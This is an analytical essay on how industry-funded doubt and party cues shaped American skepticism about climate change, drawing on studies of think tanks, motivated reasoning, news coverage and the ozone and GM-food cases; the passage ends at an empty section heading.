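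In 1984, Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute to defend President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. As the Cold War ended, the institute turned to the environment. In a 1989 report, the three men suggested that the sun had caused much of the century's warming. Singer, who ran a separate organization, disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole, secondhand smoke and climate change.

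Oreskes and Conway argue that these men were fierce anti-communists who saw government regulation as a step toward socialism. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the men came to see environmentalism as the next great threat to free markets. Singer wrote in 1989 that some of the people worried about the ozone layer probably had a hidden aim of changing the economic system.

The strongest evidence for this argument is the variety of risks the men disputed. Acid rain came largely from coal plants, the ozone hole from refrigerants and spray cans, and secondhand smoke from cigarettes. The science and the industry with money at stake differed each time, but the proposed remedy was always government regulation. The founders of the Marshall Institute also demanded much less proof when they liked the policy. They supported the missile shield although many physicists doubted it could work. They might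 have answered that Soviet missiles were the greater danger and justified more of a gamble, but that would be a political judgment about which mistake was worse.

Some of the men did receive industry money. From 1979, Seitz advised R. J. Reynolds on a medical research program worth about $45 million. The program paid for serious science, including work by Stanley Prusiner, who later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions. It also gave Reynolds a distinguished ally. Seitz's fees could help explain his sympathy for tobacco companies, but not his views on the missile shield.

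The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen offers another explanation in *Experiences of modernity in the greenhouse* (2008), a study of Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg. Physicists of their generation enjoyed great prestige and influence after the Second World War. She suggests that the three men joined the backlash against environmentalism partly to defend that status and their faith in technological progress. Her explanation is compatible with anti-communism, and three people are too few to separate the two motives cleanly. Many other physicists with similar careers accepted the climate evidence, so neither motive is enough to predict which scientists became contrarians.

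### The dispute over Nierenberg's 1983 report

Historians have argued most about Nierenberg. He chaired the National Academy of Sciences committee that wrote *Changing Climate* (1983), a major early report on carbon dioxide. The report projected substantial warming but recommended more research before any move away from fossil fuels. Oreskes, Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that its opening synthesis played down the findings in the scientists' chapters. They believed Nierenberg had sided with the committee's economists, who expected people to adapt, because their outlook fit his politics.

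Nierenberg's son Nicolas, with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel, examined the committee's records and defended him in a 2010 article. They argued that the synthesis represented the whole committee, which included Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to warn about carbon dioxide. The report also accepted the mainstream estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Few scientists in 1983 were calling for immediate cuts in emissions.

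Nierenberg's family has an obvious interest in defending him, but the defense seriously weakens the charge that he imposed his politics on the committee. If the members approved the text, the recommendation to wait was theirs too. Someone could have reached that policy judgment without doubting the science or fearing socialism. The Marshall Institute's 1989 report is better evidence that Nierenberg became a contrarian, because in it he disputed the science itself.

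### Think tanks as the link

A few elderly physicists needed help to sustain a national controversy. Think tanks gave contrarians salaries, titles, publishers and introductions to legislators. A coal company that wants to stop a particular rule can fund the same think tank as a libertarian foundation that wants less regulation in general. The think tank can hire people who already oppose regulation, so nobody has to tell them what to write.

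The 1998 oil industry plan named trade associations for oil, mining, electricity and big business as possible sources of money, and listed the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Marshall Institute among the groups that might allocate it. Representatives of the Marshall Institute and of Singer's organization had helped write the plan, along with Steve Milloy of The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, the front group that Philip Morris had helped create.

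Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008), in *The organisation of denial*, collected 141 English-language books from 1972 to 2005 that played down environmental problems, including climate change. More than 92 percent had a link to a conservative think tank, through the book's publisher or author. Many of the writers may already have doubted the problems, but without the think tanks, their books would probably have had fewer readers. In a later study of 108 books on climate, Dunlap and Jacques found that the link was noticeably weaker for self-published books, which were growing in number as some people spread doubt without a think tank's help.

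In *Institutionalizing delay* (2014), Brulle used tax records to study the income of 91 organizations that opposed action on climate change, including think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations. Together they took in just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. That income funded all their work, and some newspapers wrongly reported it as the amount spent on fighting climate action. A large conservative think tank also works on taxes, schools and defense, and tax records don't show how much of its budget goes to climate. If 5 percent of the groups' combined income went to climate, that would be about $45 million a year.

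Brulle could trace only about $64 million a year to foundations, most of them conservative. Publicly visible grants from ExxonMobil and from foundations tied to the Koch family, which owns a large oil and chemical business, fell after about 2007. Over the same period, more money came through Donors Trust, a fund that lets its contributors stay anonymous. This pattern could mean that companies hid their support, or that they stopped giving and ideological donors replaced them.

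Justin Farrell studied whether the groups' funding was connected with what they wrote. In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), he used a computer model to sort more than 40,000 texts, published by 164 organizations between 1993 and 2013, into topics. Groups with money from ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations were more likely to have written polarizing texts, and the topics they chose changed differently over time from those of other groups. These topics included the claim that carbon dioxide is good for the planet. As with the funding effect in research, donors may have picked groups that were already moving in this direction.

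### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Think tanks needed an audience that wanted to hear their message. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, then at Duke University, argued that disliking a remedy can make people doubt that the problem exists, an effect they called solution aversion. In one experiment from their 2014 paper "Solution Aversion", Republicans and Democrats read that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century. Some then read about a regulatory remedy, such as a tax on emissions, and others read about a free-market one, such as new green technology.

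Among Republicans, 22 percent of those who read about regulation agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free market. Democrats' answers did not depend on which remedy they read about. To see whether liberals also play down problems when they dislike the remedy, Campbell and Kay ran another experiment, this one about violent home break-ins. People who favored gun control were more likely to play down the problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

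Disliking a remedy can be a good reason to demand more proof before adopting it, because a mistake would do more harm, but it doesn't make the problem any less likely. Someone who expects a carbon tax to ruin the economy can reasonably oppose it at a 60 percent chance of dangerous warming, but has no reason to lower that estimate to 20 percent. More charitably, readers may have trusted the forecast less because they suspected that anyone who paired it with a tax had a political agenda.

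The figures of 22 and 55 percent are imprecise because the experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, and only some of them were Republicans. If 20 Republicans had read each version, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 33-point gap would run from about 5 to 61 points.

Larger studies have only partly supported a related idea. Kahan and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. People who first read about geoengineering, meaning technology to counteract warming, were less divided along cultural lines about whether a climate study was valid. Malcolm Fairbrother (2016), in *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, gave a national sample in Britain a short description of a plan to reflect sunlight away from the Earth. The description raised trust in climate science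 only among conservatives whom he had first asked about paying higher taxes. These results suggest that solution aversion is real under some conditions, but they don't test the original experiment directly or show that a more acceptable remedy would lastingly persuade a third of Republicans.

### From the science to the remedy

As the evidence for warming grew, opponents of climate policy relied more on arguments about remedies, though these arguments were not new. Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that a 1989 Exxon strategy memo had recommended more emphasis on "costs/political realities."

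From 2005 onward, 15 of the ExxonMobil advertorials that Supran and Oreskes examined acknowledged climate change, but 14 of them did so only by implication, usually by discussing efficiency or new technology. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) found that the company had come to talk of climate "risk" and of consumers' "demand" for energy. Talk of demand is partly true, since people do want to heat their homes, but it shifts attention from the company that sells the fuel to the people who burn it.

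Think tanks moved in a similar direction. In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), Coan, Boussalis and colleagues trained a computer model to recognize claims on the websites of 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs. Attacks on climate science and scientists were common throughout the two decades they studied, but challenges to climate policy and renewable energy became more frequent. Many of those challenges were legitimate, such as asking whether wind power raises electricity bills.

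### Doubt inside the government

In 2025, the US government reopened the dispute about the science. The EPA had concluded in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. On July 29, 2025, the agency proposed to withdraw the finding. The same day, the Energy Department released a supporting report by four scientists and an economist, all known for criticizing mainstream climate science or policy. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had run a fracking company, had chosen them himself.

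The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that many models exaggerate the warming, that the economic damage would be smaller than most people believe, and that aggressive emissions cuts might do more harm than good. More than 85 climate researchers replied with a critique of over 400 pages, accusing the report of selecting and misrepresenting evidence. In September, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute."

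Two environmental groups sued over how the department had produced the report. Federal law requires official advisory committees to have balanced membership and to meet in public. Wright had already disbanded the group that wrote the report when a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled on January 30, 2026, that the department had violated that law.

The EPA withdrew the endangerment finding on February 12, 2026, but did not use the Energy Department's report to justify the decision. It argued mainly that Congress had never authorized it to regulate vehicle emissions because of global climate change. It also said that eliminating all greenhouse gases from American vehicles would make no material difference to the global climate. A judge could accept these arguments about the law and the effect of regulation without ruling on the science. They would also make the withdrawal harder to reverse.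 A future administration could correct a mistaken reading of the evidence, but if the courts agree that the agency lacks the authority, only Congress could provide it.

Health and environmental groups challenged the withdrawal in a federal appeals court within a week. Their case relies partly on a 2007 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled, 5 to 4, that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act.

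The oil industry had wanted less than this. The American Petroleum Institute supported ending the finding for vehicles but not for stationary sources such as refineries and power plants. Federal authority over emissions can protect companies from lawsuits. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a climate lawsuit by several states against power companies because Congress had left regulation of those emissions to the EPA. If the agency has no authority over greenhouse gases, that defense weakens. People who oppose regulation on principle don't have to weigh this legal risk against the cost of regulation, as companies do.

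## How a scientific question becomes a sign of group identity

In 1997, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming were already happening (47 and 46 percent), as Dunlap reports in *Climate-Change Views*. By March 2026, the figures were 28 and 82 percent, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Companies and think tanks promoted doubt about climate change for much of this period, but tobacco companies had promoted doubt about smoking for decades without dividing the parties over whether it causes cancer.

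### The party gap since 1997

The table shows the share of each party that said the effects of global warming had already begun. The 2001 and 2010 figures come from the Gallup polls analyzed in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011).

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 |
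| 2001 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |

Gallup's figure for Democrats rose by 36 points between 1997 and 2026, while its figure for Republicans fell by 19. About two-thirds of the growth in the gap comes from Democrats moving toward the scientists' view, so explaining only Republican doubt would leave out most of the change. Gallup also polls different people each year, and a skeptical Democrat who becomes a Republican widens the gap without changing her mind about the climate.

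The parties disagree even more about the cause. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans told Gallup that rising temperatures were due more to human pollution than to natural changes. In 2026, 90 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans said so.

The Pew Research Center offers respondents more answers, including "not sure," and gets lower numbers. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. The gap between the parties has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. Republicans more often doubted the human cause than the warming itself, with 37 percent blaming natural patterns and 23 percent saying there was no solid evidence of warming.

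### The cost of disagreeing with one's group

Suppose a rancher in a conservative county comes to accept that humans are warming the planet. Her own vote and emissions are too small to change the climate, so being right does almost nothing to protect her from warming. But she could lose friends or customers if her neighbors think only liberals believe in climate change. This gives her a personal reason to judge the evidence as her neighbors do, and she may do so without noticing. If everyone reasons this way, the whole county can end up worse informed.

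Politicians who break with their party's position can face more visible consequences. In June 2010, Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who accepted climate science and had proposed a carbon tax, lost his party's primary runoff by 71 to 29 percent. He had also voted to bail out the banks, so climate was not the only reason.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested identity-protective reasoning against a simpler explanation, that people doubt climate change because they don't understand science. They gave about 1,500 American adults questions on basic science and on numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. They also asked the participants how serious a risk climate change poses, and measured whether they preferred individualism and social hierarchy or equality and collective responsibility.

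People with opposite outlooks disagreed most about climate change when their science literacy scores were highest. If poor understanding caused the disagreement, they should have agreed more as their scores rose. In *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), Kahan argued that more information can help only if no one sees accepting it as "akin to betrayal of their cultural group."

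Other surveys have found similar patterns. McCright and Dunlap found that among liberals and Democrats, more educated people were more likely to accept and worry about global warming, while among conservatives and Republicans education had a weaker or opposite effect. In 2026, Pew still found that education made a difference among Democrats but not among Republicans. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes a study that followed 1,267 Americans through the first months of the pandemic.

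These surveys show who disagrees most, but not why. People who know more science also tend to follow the news, so they are more likely to know what their party's leaders think. Well-read Republicans and Democrats could disagree more simply because each group has heard more from its own side.

### Skin cream and gun control

To find out whether people really misread evidence for political reasons, Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,111 Americans, published in 2017. Each participant saw a small table of made-up results that was easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* works through a version about gun control:

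| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In this table, crime increased in 223 of 298 cities with gun control, or 75 percent, and in 107 of 128 cities without it, or 84 percent, so gun control goes with less crime. The reader needs to compare proportions because the table has more than twice as many cities with gun control. A hasty reader compares only 223 with 107 and concludes that gun control increases crime.

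Some participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of patients whose rash got better or worse in a test of a skin cream. The experimenters swapped the column headings for half the participants in each group, which reversed the right answer. On the skin cream, more numerate people did better whichever answer was right. On gun control, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result favored their side than when it didn't, compared with about 25 for the less numerate.

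Kahan's explanation was that numerate people accept the hasty answer when they like it, but check the proportions and find the mistake when they don't. Less numerate people can't find the mistake even when they want to. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, says numerate people use their skills "in the service of identity-protective goals."

### What later experiments found

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the result about numeracy. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 philosophy paper, lists four studies from 2020 to 2022 that did not find such effects. In 2017, Kahan and Ellen Peters disputed early reports of failed replications.

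In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) then ran a large test on five contentious issues with a nationally representative sample. More numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not the result suited their politics. The pattern in the original study may have been noise, because its 1,111 participants were split among four tables, with about 280 for each, and splitting them again by party and numeracy leaves only a few dozen in some groups.

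In the new study, people were still more accurate when the right answer agreed with their side, even after the researchers took their prior beliefs into account. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) similarly reports that numeracy did not change how strongly people's attitudes biased their reading of climate evidence, though more numerate people made smaller errors overall. *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023) reports that people's first conclusions favored their ideology, but much less so once the researchers had simplified the problem.

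So there is good evidence that people read data somewhat more favorably to their own side, but little evidence that mathematical skill makes this worse. This weakens the gloomiest interpretation of the 2012 survey, that better education only makes people better at fooling themselves, but it doesn't contradict what the survey itself found.

### Trust as an alternative explanation

James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in a 2019 article that people who want to be accurate can still disagree about climate change if they trust different sources. Suppose two people each think there is a 50 percent chance that humans are causing global warming, and a panel of scientists then announces that humans are. Both think the panel was 95 percent likely to say this if it's true. But the first thinks the panel was only 10 percent likely to say it if it's false, while the second suspects the scientists of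 having a political agenda and puts that chance at 80 percent.

By Bayes' rule, the announcement multiplies the first person's odds by 95/10, or 9.5, and the second person's by 95/80, or about 1.2. The first is now 90 percent sure and the second 54 percent. This 36-point gap opened even though both heard the same announcement and reasoned correctly from it, and neither was concerned with what other people think.

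Many experiments are hard to interpret because they don't separate the effect of group identity from that of prior beliefs. When a Republican rejects a climate study, she may be protecting her identity, or she may doubt it because it conflicts with what she has heard from people she trusts, much as a physicist would dismiss a report of a perpetual motion machine. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out in 2020 that party and prior belief usually go together, so an experiment that varies whether evidence suits someone's party often also varies whether it fits their prior beliefs. The 2023 study that Tappin and Rand worked on took account of prior beliefs and still found an advantage for politically welcome results, so trust and prior belief probably don't explain everything.

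The two explanations also overlap. Someone might distrust climate scientists because a past prediction failed, or because her group dislikes their conclusions. In the second case, identity has already shaped her reasoning, but an experiment that starts from her existing distrust won't detect that. Distrust between the parties is widespread. Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views* cites a 2023 poll in which 95 percent of Republicans viewed the Democratic Party unfavorably and 93 percent of Democrats viewed the Republican Party unfavorably.

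Part of the gap between parties in ordinary polls may also come from people who give the answer expected of their side without quite believing it. John Bullock and colleagues reported in 2015 that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the party gap on politically charged factual questions.

### Did news coverage spread the doubt?

If industry doubt opened the gap, newspapers were an obvious way for it to reach the public. In a 2004 paper, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They found that 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. They called this a bias because scientists were not evenly divided. Researchers now call the practice false balance.

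In the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that false balance was less common than this suggests. Contrarians never appeared in more than 25 percent of the articles they studied, which ran from 1984 to 2014. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16 percent of their messages denied climate science, mostly around the Kyoto negotiations. Only 8 percent of the articles that Merkley and Stecula coded by hand treated the sides as equals or rejected the science.

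The figures of 53 and 8 percent conflict less than they seem to, because the Boykoffs' study covered articles only through 2002 and much of the coverage in the longer study came later, after interest in the subject had surged. The essay also reports that nearly 45 percent of coverage emphasized scientific uncertainty in 1997, and around 10 percent did by 2014. (Emphasizing uncertainty isn't always false balance, since some of the uncertainty was real.) False balance was therefore probably common when the party gap first opened, but it had become rare by the time the gap was widest, so it can't explain why the gap kept growing.

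Unawareness of scientists' views does not explain why Republicans became more doubtful about global warming between 1997 and 2008. In the polls Dunlap examined, the share of Republicans who said most scientists believe warming is occurring rose from 39 to 56 percent over that period, while the share who thought it had already begun fell from 47 to 41 percent.

But counting articles may understate the contrarians' influence. In Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, the climate communicator George Marshall replies that a confident performer with a good story is more persuasive than a nervous scientist full of caveats. Conservative talk radio matters too, since Rush Limbaugh, who had millions of listeners, was attacking the evidence for global warming in the 1990s.

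### Following party leaders

Most people have no time to study climate models, so they rely on shortcuts such as elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other prominent figures about what people like themselves believe. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes voters who follow these cues almost mechanically, with little regard for their accuracy.

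The order of events fits this explanation. According to Dunlap, the parties in Congress were already noticeably divided on the environment after Republicans won the House in 1994. Among voters, Democrats' support for more environmental spending was typically only about 10 points higher than Republicans' until the mid-1990s, and the gap widened after that.

Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans around the time of the debate over Kyoto in the fall of 1997. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, published in Resources, reports that opinion in the country as a whole hardly seemed to move, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans had drifted apart.

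Voters can also react against leaders they dislike. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate skepticism and compared it with politicians' messages in the news. Messages from Democrats were associated with later skepticism among Republicans. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science expressed more skepticism about it.

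In some recent years, Democratic leaders appeared in more than half of news stories about climate change. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, appeared in more than half of Fox News Channel's climate stories in 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out. About 75 percent of Republicans had an unfavorable view of him. Republican leaders were less visible, and their messages were less consistent. Under President George W. Bush, fewer than 20 percent of those messages cast doubt on climate science. In President Obama's second term, over 40 percent rejected either the science or policies to cut emissions.

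Merkley and Stecula's conclusion that Democratic messages are the most likely explanation for Republican doubt goes further than their evidence. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that members adapted what they said about climate change to news stories and outside events. The same event could therefore prompt a Democrat to give a speech and annoy a Republican who never heard the speech. A Democrat who calls for action on climate change also usually proposes regulation or taxes, so what looks like a reaction to the speaker may partly be a reaction to the proposed policy, known as solution aversion.

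John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, had proposed legislation to cut carbon emissions, and Dunlap wondered that spring whether Republican voters would move toward his position. Two years later, the share of Republican voters who thought warming had begun had fallen from 41 to 29 percent. But McCain had lost the election, and the new Democratic president supported limits on emissions that most Republicans in Congress opposed. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argue that the recession, which began around the same time, was the main reason public concern declined.

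*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution. Conservatives are more likely to hold both. But following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, and it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Many Americans learn to reject evolution at church or at home, whether or not politicians question it. Doubts about climate change seem to depend much more on what politicians and commentators say.

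Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found party divisions over other environmental problems similar to those over climate change. A general split between the parties over environmental regulation would more easily produce this result than a campaign aimed only at climate science.

On balance, party leaders explain the shape and timing of the gap better than industry messages to the public do. But Merkley and Stecula accept that the industry's denial campaign may have influenced Republican officeholders. If a think tank with oil money persuaded a senator, and the senator's voters then followed him, a study of news stories would attribute the change to the senator and miss the think tank's role. Nobody has measured how often the industry influenced voters in this way.

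### Conservatives in other countries

In a 2018 study of more than 5,000 people in 25 countries, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues measured how closely climate skepticism correlated with several kinds of conservatism and with belief in conspiracy theories. The correlations were stronger and more consistent in the United States than in any of the other 24 countries, and in most of those countries they were weak. This suggests that conservative beliefs do not naturally lead people to reject climate science.

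The samples averaged only about 200 people per country. A correlation from a sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so the ranking of individual countries is uncertain. But the overall pattern is hard to explain if something in conservatism itself makes people reject climate science. A conservative in a country where the main parties agree about the science can accept it without seeming disloyal.

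These results are consistent with the influence of both party leaders and industry. Hornsey and colleagues found that conservatism was more strongly linked to skepticism in countries with high carbon emissions per person, where fossil fuel companies have more to lose and more money to spend. The United States has high emissions, an unusually large network of conservative think tanks and two parties that disagree about climate policy, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these causes.

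### Telling people what scientists agree on

Attempts to reduce doubt can help identify its causes. If people are skeptical mainly because they think scientists disagree, correcting that impression should change their minds. If they are protecting their identities, the correction should fail or even backfire among conservatives.

A 2024 study led by Bojana Većkalov and Sandra Geiger tested this with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Others also read that 88 percent agree that climate change is a crisis. A control group read about something else.

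The 97 percent message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average reader gave a higher estimate than about 68 percent of the control group. But it raised belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which puts the average reader above 52 to 54 percent of the control group. It did not directly increase support for public action, and adding the line about a crisis made no difference.

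The messages did not backfire, and they worked better among people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists, partly because those people had started further from the correct figure. This is evidence against a strong version of identity-protective reasoning, in which people reject any fact that threatens their group. But beliefs about climate change itself changed only slightly, which also counts against the idea that misunderstanding the consensus causes most of the doubt. Many participants accepted that scientists agree but remained about as skeptical as before, much as Republicans had between 1997 and 2008.

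The participants volunteered online and answered soon after reading a short message. Hearing about the consensus for years from people they trust might affect them more, or less if they also heard from people who dispute it.

### Warning people about misleading arguments

Some researchers try to prepare people for misleading arguments by first showing them a weakened form of the argument and explaining what is wrong with it. They call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines.

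In a 2017 experiment with about 2,000 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues used a real petition claiming that over 31,000 American scientists reject the consensus on climate change. Telling people about the 97 percent agreement among climate scientists raised their estimates of agreement by about 20 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when they saw the petition afterward. A brief warning that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the gain. A detailed explanation of the petition's flaws, such as fake signatures and how few signatories were climate scientists, preserved almost two-thirds. The warnings helped Republicans as well as Democrats.

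This experiment shows how the industry's approach could work, since one contrarian document canceled the effect of an accurate message. But it measured what people thought scientists believe more than it measured their own beliefs. The warning also addressed the specific petition that people were about to see, but real campaigners can always produce a new argument.

Larger trials have been less encouraging. In 2024, Tobia Spampatti and colleagues reported an experiment with 6,816 people in 12 countries. They tried six kinds of preparation, such as explaining the consensus or giving people reasons to trust climate scientists, and then showed participants real climate disinformation. The disinformation lowered belief in climate change by about 0.16 standard deviations, and the researchers found almost no evidence that any of the six protected people. So misleading messages can reduce belief,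 at least briefly, and a general warning may do little to prevent this.

In a field trial published in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short YouTube advertisements that explained common tricks, such as emotional language and false choices, without mentioning climate change. About 22,600 people answered a single test question, which the treatment group received within a day of seeing a video. Those who had seen a video were about 5 percentage points better at recognizing the trick. That effect could add up across millions of viewers, but recognizing a trick in a test question is very different from changing your mind about a subject that divides your friends from your opponents.

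Changing the speaker may work better than changing the message. In a 2018 experiment by Benegal and Scruggs, corrections of climate misinformation were most effective when they came from Republicans. A Republican speaker may show other Republicans that they can accept the science without changing sides, and they may also trust a fellow Republican more. Americans seldom hear such a speaker in the news. In the later years that Merkley and Stecula studied, fewer than 10 percent of climate stories included a message of any kind from Republican leaders.

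## Which conditions produce politicized skepticism, and where it failed to take hold

The tobacco and oil industries both paid for doubt, but Americans split by party over climate change and not over smoking. To explain such differences, it helps to state the suspected causes as claims that a case could contradict. According to these claims, politicized skepticism is more likely to arise and last when:

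1. regulation would cost a few firms a great deal;
2. no substitute for the product is ready;
3. the harm is delayed or statistical, so nobody can easily prove what made a particular person ill;
4. the proposed remedy offends an ideology;
5. party leaders take opposite sides;
6. the threatened party holds much of the evidence.

Cases in which doubt faded, or spread without an industry behind it, test this list better than tobacco, PFAS and climate change do, because the list comes from cases like those three.

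### Why DuPont stopped disputing the ozone evidence

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, helped pay for research while urging Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs, and promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

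Johnson Wax, one of DuPont's customers, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed. The government banned most aerosol uses in 1978. When it proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up an industry alliance to resist them. In the early 1980s DuPont's doubts had some scientific support, because new estimates cut the expected ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. As the threat of regulation faded, the company stopped funding its research on substitutes.

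In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. The next year, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tried. DuPont had previously argued that regulators should wait because research would soon settle the question, but it then came out in favor of an international limit. In its 1986 statement, the company still saw no immediate hazard, but it said that settling the question could take decades, so it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" in the meantime.

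DuPont also had little to lose. According to Smith (1998), CFCs provided only 2 percent of its sales, and its after-tax profit on them in the early 1980s was about 3 percent, which would be about $18 million on annual sales of $600 million. The substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs and be harder to make, so DuPont would have fewer competitors. But customers would not buy them while cheap CFCs were available, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market. Customers could bear the higher price because a refrigerator contains little refrigerant. If a $500 refrigerator held $2 worth of CFCs, a tenfold increase in the refrigerant's price would add $18. An international rule would also bind DuPont's European rivals, which had gained market share when the United States restricted aerosols on its own.

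In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They acted before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, though strong evidence arrived within months. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still said the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, the company announced a complete phase-out, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. A scientific panel had just found ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

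DuPont said it was following the science, while Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it had made the commercial decision in 1986. Both can be partly right, because the new evidence also made stricter rules more likely. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement a partial solution and says business played a key role in strengthening it later. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the treaty has stopped 99 percent of production. DuPont's substitutes eventually earned more than Freon, its brand of CFCs, according to CNN Money's *The ozone lesson* (2007).

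Some conservatives objected to the treaty on ideological grounds, as Singer had, but the parties did not divide over it. President Reagan supported it and the Senate approved it 83 to 0. In 1995, Tom DeLay, one of the most powerful Republicans in the House, tried to repeal the American ban on CFCs. By then manufacturers had invested heavily in substitutes, and his effort failed.

DuPont's small stake in CFCs can't fully explain why it stopped opposing a ban on them. C8, the PFAS chemical it used to make Teflon, also probably brought in only about 4 percent of its revenue, yet the company kept evidence about it private for decades. One difference is that university and government scientists could measure ozone themselves, while outsiders knew little about C8. Another is that DuPont stood to do better business under a CFC ban.

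### Genetically modified food

The usual roles are reversed in the debate over genetically modified food, because the companies with the most at stake cite the scientific consensus and their critics dispute it. The National Academies found no substantiated evidence in 2016 that such food is riskier to eat than other food. But in Pew Research Center surveys published in 2015, 37 percent of American adults called it safe, compared with 88 percent of members of the country's largest general scientific society.

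Doubters of genetically modified food come from both parties. In 2016, 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats told Pew that such food is worse for health than other food. That year, Congress passed a labeling law with votes from both parties, and President Obama signed it.

In 2012, seed and food companies spent about $46 million to defeat a California proposal to label genetically modified food, roughly five times what its supporters spent, and won by 51 to 49 percent. Sellers of organic food gain customers when people worry about modified crops, so both sides had a financial interest. But neither Democratic nor Republican leaders took up the issue. Distrust of large corporations may lead some people on the left to oppose these crops, and unease about tampering with nature may do the same for some on the right. Worried shoppers could also buy organic food without waiting for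 a law. Any of these could explain why the parties did not divide, and the surveys don't show which mattered most.

### Two vaccines against cancer

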